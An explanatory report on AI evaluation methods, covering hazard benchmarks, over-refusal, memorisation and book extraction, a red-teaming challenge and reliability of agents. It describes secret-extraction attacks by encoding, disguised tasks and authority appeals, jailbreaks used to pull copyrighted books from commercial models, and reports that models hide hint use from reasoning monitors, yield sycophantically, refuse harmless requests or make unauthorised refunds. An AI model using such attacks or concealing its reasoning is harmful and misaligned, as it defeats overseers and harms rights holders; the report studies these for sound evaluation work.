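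For most crimes, an answer may give information but must not enable, encourage or endorse the act. For example, a character in a story can urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the model can't urge the user to do so. The rule for specialised advice is cruder because it requires only a disclaimer, not accuracy. An answer with the wrong dose of a medicine passes if it includes a warning to consult a doctor, while an answer with the correct dose fails if it has no warning.

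The new attribute is broader than toxicity but does not cover all of it. AILuminate's hate rule allows answers that demean people for their profession or politics, and AILuminate has no category for profanity, so replacing RealToxicityPrompts with it would leave ordinary rudeness untested.

### Hidden prompts and secret judges

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. A judge labels the replies the same way as in the jailbreak benchmark. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a researcher. The test does not cover skilled attackers.

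MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, and offers a separate practice set of the same size. The secrecy is imperfect because testing a model through its developer's servers requires sending the prompts to the developer.

The judge is a group of language models whose verdicts MLCommons combines. Using several reduces the risk that one company's judge will favour that company's products. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses, since a developer could otherwise install the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. As a result, outsiders can't examine the judges' errors for themselves.

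### How AILuminate turns violations into grades

The score is the percentage of answers that violate the rules. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*:

- **Excellent:** no more than 0.1% violations, whatever the reference
- **Very Good:** S* of 0.5 or less
- **Good:** S* between 0.5 and 1.5
- **Fair:** S* from 1.5 to just under 3
- **Poor:** S* of 3 or more

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and uses the worse of their two scores. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time. The table shows how an improvement from 4% to 2% would affect three models that had not changed:

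| Violations | Grade with a 4% reference | Grade with a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Very Good | Good |
| 5% | Good | Fair |
| 7% | Fair | Poor |

A relative grade helps buyers compare products, but it doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable. The overall grade also counts every violation equally, so tax advice without a disclaimer lowers it as much as help with a chemical weapon. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and buyers should look at those first.

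Like the jailbreak benchmark's judge, these judges flag many safe answers. The false flags can lower a model's grade, so Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that the effect is limited because the reference has the same problem. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also flag 3% of safe answers. A model with 0.5% true violations would score 3.5%, and a reference with 2% would score 4.9%. The ratio of the model's score to the reference's would rise from 0.25 to 0.71, lowering the model's grade from "Very Good" to "Good". Even a model that never broke a rule could not get "Excellent".

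### Published results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives named results for 15 systems in English:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with a filter, Mistral Large with a filter |
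| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

These models are long obsolete, so their grades don't indicate how current products would perform. Adding a filter raised both Mistral models from "Fair" to "Good". Gemma 2 9b did better than Llama 3.1 405B, even though the Llama model is about 45 times larger.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the filtered Mistral Large as "Very Good" and adds Phi 4 with the same grade. Anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade should therefore give its date.

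According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate family has covered 109 models, but many of the results are anonymous. In a trial version in Chinese, MLCommons rated three unnamed systems "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". It left out one model each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. When developers can opt out of a public ranking, the models that remain are likely to score better than the market as a whole.

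### Over-refusal

As with jailbreak tests, a model could get a perfect score on AILuminate by refusing everything. Real models can make a milder version of this mistake, called over-refusal, by declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to kill a process on a computer or which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

AILuminate doesn't measure whether a system refuses too much. MLCommons instead forbids developers to tune a system to refuse the benchmark's topics, and can ban those who break its rules. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which examines the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. But its headline score averages five tests, and a model that refused everything would do very well on the three made up of harmful or hostile requests. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, so the average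 hardly distinguishes them.

Two separate scores are more informative. Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look similar:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests answered | 60 | 97 |

Model A is the safer choice on the harm score alone, but model B is probably better for a homework helper or a pharmacy's chatbot, unless its three extra failures are very serious. The harmless requests in the test have to resemble harmful ones, because nearly every model will answer a request for a pancake recipe.

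A helpfulness score can also reveal models that are safe only because they are incompetent. In a pilot test that combined images with questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems avoided unsafe answers because they misunderstood the request. Such a model could become more dangerous as its abilities improve, even if its developer never weakens its safeguards.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cover a wider range of behaviour and report desirable and undesirable behaviour separately, which shows differences that a single average would have hidden. Across 48,540 simulated conversations, ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The models also differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding harm, but by only 15.9 in being helpful.

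### Harmful content outside American English

The AILuminate team wrote its prompts and rules in American English and followed US cultural norms, so translation alone does not adapt the test to another culture. For Hindi, MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists.

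Classifiers have the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Hindi insult would count as harmless. Scores can also be too high, as when Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

RabakBench, a benchmark of about 5,300 items, tests safety filters on Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) and other local languages. *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports that on Singlish, Amazon's Bedrock filter had an F1 score of 71.2 for hateful text and 29.8 for insults. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and 100 is perfect. At 29.8, even a filter with no false warnings would catch fewer than one insult in five. Singlish may not fully explain the low score,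 since insults may be hard to classify in any variety of English. Still, a company in Singapore has good reason to test that filter further before relying on it to catch insults.

*SGHateCheck* (2024) can show where such a classifier goes wrong. It has 28 kinds of test for Singlish, 26 for Mandarin, and 21 each for Malay and Tamil. Each kind isolates one skill, such as recognising a threat or distinguishing a hateful statement from a reply that quotes it to object. The number varies because some tests don't make sense in every language. Malay and Tamil have no tests with altered spellings, so an overall score in Tamil is not directly comparable with one in Singlish. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, and includes Singlish and Mandarin texts with disguised wording.

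These tests measure whether a system recognises harmful text, while the baseline attribute is whether a model produces it. An evaluator needs to measure both, because if a model insults someone in Singlish and the judge doesn't recognise the insult, the model's toxicity score will improve.

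## Measuring data governance: memorised and leaked data

Of the five baseline attributes, data governance matches its principle least closely. The tests that the AI Verify Foundation recommends check only whether a model repeats its training text. They do not measure the quality, lineage or lawful use of the data, or whether the model leaks information it receives during use.

### What the tests leave out

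A tester can learn little from a model's answers about how its developer obtained the training data. For example, a good summary of a news story doesn't show whether the developer had a licence for the newspaper or which archive the article came from. Someone with access to the training data could measure parts of their quality directly. The foundation suggests checking how well the data represent different demographic groups, how much toxic text they contain, and whether they include questions from the benchmarks used to test the model. It leaves these checks to future work. COMPL-AI's requirement on training data also depends on access to the data.

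Documentation has to cover the rest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers write the summary themselves. They name their main datasets and the web domains they scraped most, but they don't have to list individual works. A novelist often won't be able to tell whether a particular book was in the data, though a newspaper may find its website in a summary.

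Memorisation tests can help check that account by showing that a text was in the training data, but they can't show that a text was left out. If a model reproduces a long passage from an obscure book, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, even if the summary doesn't list it. If the model can't reproduce the passage, the book may still have been included, because models memorise only part of what they are trained on.

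### Completing a passage and recovering an address

For data that are not personal, the baseline uses a test from HELM. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text that was probably in its training data, such as a book, and compares the model's continuation with the original. HELM measures the longest matching sequence and the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance can identify near-copies that have no long exact match, such as a continuation with one wrong word in every ten.

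For personal data, the baseline uses DecodingTrust's test with the Enron emails. The tester supplies a person's name, or the text that came just before an email address in a real message, and counts how often the model gives the correct address. The test assumes that the emails were in the model's training data. If they weren't, a score of zero is no evidence that the model protects personal data.

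The score can also be too high. Company addresses often follow a pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, so a model can use the pattern to produce an address it never memorised. Running the same test on addresses created after the model's training ended would show how often this happens. The Enron emails are also unusual because researchers have copied and reused them for two decades, so a model is more likely to have memorised an address from them than one that appeared once on a website.

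### One try or a hundred

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common measure of memorisation, discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data in two, typically into halves of 50 tokens, and gives the model the first half. The passage counts as extracted if the model produces the second half exactly.

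Testers usually try to extract a memorised passage only once, with the model set to choose the most probable token at every step, whereas chatbots normally pick at random among several likely tokens. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the usual method produced 36 correct tokens, then failed because the correct next token was only the second most probable. With random choice, the same model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

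Their probabilistic version takes repeated tries into account with the same formula as for repeated jailbreaks. If q is the chance that one try reproduces the passage, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and n = 100, P is about 0.63. A tester who tried only once would have a 99% chance of recording the passage as safe. An attacker would need 230 tries for a 90% chance of extracting it. The formula fits better here than for jailbreaks, because the tester sends an identical prompt each time and the random choices are independent. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched it.

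The tester can calculate q from one pass through the model instead of running all these tries. This value is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend limits for n and P, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. A stock phrase is harmless however often it appears, but a credit card number could do harm even if it appeared only once in a thousand tries, because a thief can check which numbers work.

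### Books in open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated q for the second half of each window. Their measure, coverage, is the share of the book that lies within at least one passage whose q reaches a chosen level.

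| Model | Book | Coverage at q ≥ 1% | At q ≥ 10% | At q ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

The developers of all three models had trained them on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Most of the 200 books gave results like those for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages the researchers sampled from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984*. A developer who published only the average would be accurate but would omit cases like *1984*, which matter most to copyright owners.

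Coverage also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% when the tester supplied 50 tokens at a time and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same amount of supplied text and the same minimum q.

Cooper and colleagues checked that their method didn't count coincidences by running it on books published after the Llama models' training had ended. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of one copyrighted book that it reproduced were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A model can therefore reproduce a short part of a book without having been trained on that book.

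This method needs half the text to recover the other half, so it isn't a practical way to pirate a novel. In a separate experiment, however, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only the book's first few words. The similarity score was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Books in commercial products

Commercial products have refusals and filters that are meant to prevent such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four of them in August and September 2025. They first checked whether the model would continue a book's opening. If it did, they asked it repeatedly for more, without supplying any further text from the book. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words and divided the number of matching words by the length of the book.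 These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because the experiments used different settings for each one. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is still about 3,200 words. That model refused to continue after the first chapter. The result is therefore evidence that its safeguards worked at that point, and the model may have memorised much more. In most of the team's experiments, the share recovered was 10% or less.

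As a control, the team tried the method on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after training had ended for all four models, and recovered nothing. They told the developers about the problem in September and waited 90 days before publishing. After those 90 days, the method still worked on some of the products.

A looser definition of a match can produce much higher numbers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned commercial and open models on some of an author's books, gave them detailed summaries of passages from another book, and had them write each passage 100 times. It reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by chance,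 especially when the outputs together are about 100 times as long as the book. The summaries may also have revealed some of the wording.

Cooper's objection is sound, although Cooper co-authored competing measurements and is not a neutral critic. The study had no control using books the models could not have memorised, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. It also found matches of several hundred words in a row, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper published the criticism after people considering lawsuits asked about using the study as evidence.

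### What courts have made of memorisation

In November 2025, courts in Germany and the United Kingdom reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains a copy of its training data. In the German case, ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics by nine songwriters largely word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm briefing. The Munich court decided that memorisation inside the model is itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the ruling covers only the lyrics in dispute. The case has gone to a higher court.

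In the British case, the court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. US courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper (2026) reviewed the law in November 2026 in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Two US judges had ruled in 2025 that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

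Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfactory as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) Such a rule would make q and n legally important, but a court would still have to decide how many tries count as straightforward. It could also find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that class actions on behalf of all authors are a poor way to settle claims about memorisation.

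In the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. One reason was that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Reliable records of data lineage could have shown whether it had.

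In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar also concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves articles from the web and reuses them in its answers. He treats such retrieval, but not training, as an online use of a press publication. His opinion does not bind the court. A memorisation test would miss this copying because the chatbot works from the article it has just retrieved, not from memory.

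### Leaks during use

Applications also receive private information that was never in the training data, such as customers' messages, personnel files and the developer's hidden instructions. Repeating it is often appropriate. For example, a clinic's AI assistant should tell a doctor about a patient's diagnosis but keep it from the patient's employer. Whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who shares it with whom, and under what conditions, a principle the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity.

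A tester therefore needs a rule about who may receive what information, and has to make requests both as someone entitled to it and as someone who is not. As with over-refusal, the tester should report both the share of forbidden requests that cause a leak and the share of legitimate requests that the application answers. Memorisation tests have no equivalent of the second share because they measure only whether the model can reproduce the text.

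A tester can make scoring easier by planting an artificial secret, such as a password, and searching the output for it, but this misses partial leaks. In an example from IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), an application refused to reveal a password, "SUNFLOWER", but hinted that it was related to gardening, growth and beauty. IMDA marked the result as no leak, although many people could have guessed the word.

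### Singapore's 2026 red teaming challenge

The example comes from a challenge that IMDA held in Singapore in January 2026. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, with backgrounds including AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics, tried to extract planted secrets from seven simulated applications. They had three hours to attack each application in English and in a language of their own country. The 12 regional languages included Khmer, Hindi, Korean and Malay. Each application ran on either Google's Gemma 3 or SEA-LION, AI Singapore's version of Gemma 3.

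| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Average in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording whose intent the application fails to recognise | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling, characters or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Requests disguised as another task | 46% | 47% |

Protection was clearly weaker in regional languages than in English against the first two types of attack, almost the same for disguised tasks, and stronger against social and cultural appeals. IMDA concludes that protection in English doesn't carry over to other languages, which fits the results for the first two types best. It also says the English applications effectively identify the intent behind different phrasings, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 48%.

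The comparison between languages also has limitations. The same people attacked the same seven applications in both languages, so what they learned in one could have helped them in the other. The regional average combines results from two models. The rates are shares of all attempts, so they depend on how long people kept trying an attack that wasn't working.

One participant needed 58 attempts to extract a secret in English but only one in Khmer. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, gives the times as 1.09 hours in English and zero in Khmer. Singaporean participants found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, so a company that only translates its English test prompts may underestimate the risk. A method that worked quickly in Vietnamese worked much less well when participants tried Vietnamese prompts on applications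 in other languages.

These figures don't measure how often real products leak, because the applications were simulations and some had deliberately weak protection. IMDA also suspects that the random characters in some secrets made them harder for the model to protect, a difficulty that might not apply to a name or a salary.

The most important finding for testing is that the same prompt could cause a leak in one run and a refusal in another. IMDA therefore recommends running each prompt many times, with small changes in wording and in every language the application supports. Even then, a tester who sees 20 refusals in a row can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row.

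## Principles left without a baseline attribute

Singapore left the principles of reproducibility, explainability, human oversight and transparency out of its baseline. Reproducibility is lacking, for example, when the same prompt causes a leak in one run and a refusal in the next. Evaluators can now measure parts of all four principles, but the rest depends on the organisation using the model.

### Knowing how far to trust an answer

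Explaining an output means finding out what produced it. The AI Verify Foundation follows NIST in separating explainability, which concerns the mechanism behind an output, from interpretability, which concerns why the model gave that output and what it means for the intended use. Guldimann and colleagues had no practical way to measure either in a large model. Under "interpretability", COMPL-AI therefore tests calibration, using a measure called expected calibration error (ECE):

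ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The tester sorts N answers into bins by the model's confidence. For each bin b, the tester takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then weights it by the bin's share of the answers, n_b / N. Here is an example with 100 answers and two bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
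| Below 70% | 40 | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 70% or more | 60 | 90% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All | 100 | | | | **0.11** |

COMPL-AI converts calibration error into a score on which 1 is best. It measures a model's confidence both by having the model assess its own answers to trivia questions and by reading the probabilities the model gives to multiple-choice options. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.79 on the first test and 0.43 on the second, so a calibration score means little unless the reader knows the method and the questions used.

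A low calibration error helps a user decide how much to rely on a model's answers in general, but it doesn't explain any particular answer. A model that predicts loan defaults could be perfectly calibrated whether it relied on applicants' debts or on their ethnicity.

The measure can also miss problems that affect whether to trust a model's answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to check. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. For example, a model that is 80% confident in every answer about law and history has an error of zero if it gets 60% of the law questions and all the history questions right, and there are equal numbers of each. Testers should therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a right answer has higher confidence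 than a wrong one when the two are paired.

### Does the stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation, and researchers have a simple way to check whether it is a faithful one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
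3. If the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning acknowledges its influence.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

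Models mention hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. The answer therefore mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases. However, the study identified mentions by searching for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it.

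Classifying the reasoning is a serious problem for these tests. Young reports that three classification methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A ten-point difference between models in separate studies could therefore come from the use of different classifiers.

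Acknowledging one planted hint also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. In another study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Unfaithful reasoning may still be useful to a monitor if it often contains signs of bad behaviour, as Baker and colleagues have argued. But Chen and colleagues found that when training led a model to exploit hints more, the model disclosed using them less than 2% of the time. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed nearly all those cases.

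Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's computations through its internal activity, might eventually give better explanations. In 2024 Guldimann and colleagues judged that most such methods did not scale to realistic uses. Young's 2026 review describes experiments that look in the internal activity for information missing from the written reasoning, which could help detect unfaithful explanations. These methods are promising for research, but they require access to the model's internals, so they can't yet be used to test every model.

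### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off its random choice of tokens, but the output can still change between runs.

Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Real chips are far more precise, but the order of addition still affects the last digits. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model picks and all the text after it.

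The order of the calculations changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses how to divide up its sums partly by the size of the batch. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason nearly all online models give inconsistent results. Fixing the random seed controls only the deliberate randomness (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026), so other people's requests can still affect the answer.

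The effect is large enough to matter in a benchmark. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a program for running language models, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. That could move a model's accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points, though changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

Engineers can prevent this by making each request's calculations independent of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but its server handled about 61.5% less work. SGLang's developers later reduced the loss to about 34%. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had a method that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes they tested.

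A setting labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) require that the same model, set-up, prompt and starting random state always produce exactly the same next-token scores. They tested four deterministic configurations of two popular programs. Three passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some tests of every kind with Gemma 3 4B. Many of the differences in scores may be too small to change an answer. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than the programs' standard modes.

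### Measuring the reliability of agents

Even a perfectly deterministic model may give a different result when a user rewords a request or a tool fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all:

| Part | What the tester measures |
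|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls with reworded requests, tool failures or changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

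To measure consistency of outcome, the tester runs each task several times, finds each task's success rate p, and averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each. One always succeeds at the same six tasks and always fails the other four, while the other succeeds three times out of five at every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. The first agent's owner can avoid failures by not giving it those four tasks, but the second agent's failures are unpredictable.

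The consistency measure is less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. An agent that is right 95% of the time can't score below 0.81, and an agent that always fails scores 1. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0. Evaluators should therefore publish accuracy and the number of runs alongside the score.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks.

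Progress was uneven across the parts of reliability. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. A developer that reported only the improvement in calibration would hide these uneven results.

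These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, so they may not hold for other agents. The original customer service benchmark had errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, which left 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved nearly every agent's predictability score, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

### Is reproducibility always desirable?

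Singapore objected in 2023 that creative writing benefits from variety. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and they let evaluators leave out measures that don't suit the use. But they also describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two, given the same request and policy. The agent should reach the same decision every time, even if the wording of its reply varies.

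The 2023 argument is therefore a weak reason to leave consistency out of the baseline, though it is a good reason not to require identical text from every model. Many of the baseline's questions, including those in BBQ, have definite answers. An evaluator could ask each one five times and publish how often the results agree, which would need more computing but no new benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier version of the reliability study, similarly argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and that one run cannot show that a capability is reliable.

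Exactly identical output also helps auditors, who can verify that published answers came from the stated model by reproducing the developer's test run token by token.

### Transparency and human oversight

One easily tested part of transparency is whether a model identifies itself as an AI. On COMPL-AI's disclosure test, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3-70B and Llama 2-13B scored 1.00 in 2024, while the larger Llama 2-70B scored 0.89. The correct answer to every question on the test is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would also get a perfect score. Adding questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Are you an AI?", would fix this. Tests of a product should also use its real instructions, since these may give the model a human name and personality.

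Accepting correction is harder to test, because a model should not accept every correction. Young cites research in which five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. A tester could correct some of a model's wrong answers and dispute some of its right ones, then report how often it gives way in each case. A model that always gives way would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

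Testers can also check whether agents respect limits that people set. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model examine records of customer service runs for violations such as unauthorised changes to bookings. The most recent models broke the rules much less often. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. The safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of runs and an agent with severe ones in 1% would both score 0.99. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too.

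None of these tests shows whether anyone is supervising the system. The table separates what a tester can measure in a model from what an organisation has to demonstrate with documents or an audit:

| Principle | Test of the model or agent | Check on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Whether its reasoning acknowledges a planted hint | Whether staff have instructions for interpreting its outputs |
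| Reproducibility | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome | Whether it records the model version and settings |
| Transparency | Whether it admits to being an AI | Whether it tells users about the AI and its limitations |
| Human oversight | Whether it obeys limits and accepts valid corrections | Whether a trained person has the time and authority to overrule it |
| Security | Whether it resists attacks | Whether it controls access to the model and its data |
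| Accountability | None | Whether particular people answer for the system's decisions |

The two columns affect each other. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The quality of the checking therefore matters, but a document can show only that a reviewer exists. An organisation could measure the checking by adding known mistakes to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

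## Whether a score supports a claim about a principle

Tests need checking, just as human reviewers do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on tests that somebody built. Whether better results justify the word "safer" depends on what the tests measure, and social scientists have long had methods for determining what a test measures.

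### Definitions and disputes about values

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with the example of height. Even with a ruler, somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. Errors can also differ between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging more profiles will not remove the error.

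Researchers can't observe socioeconomic status or fairness directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, and the inference may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages each claimant received in a one-month period. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could add the payments correctly but mistake the £2,000 total for the person's monthly wage and cut their benefit.

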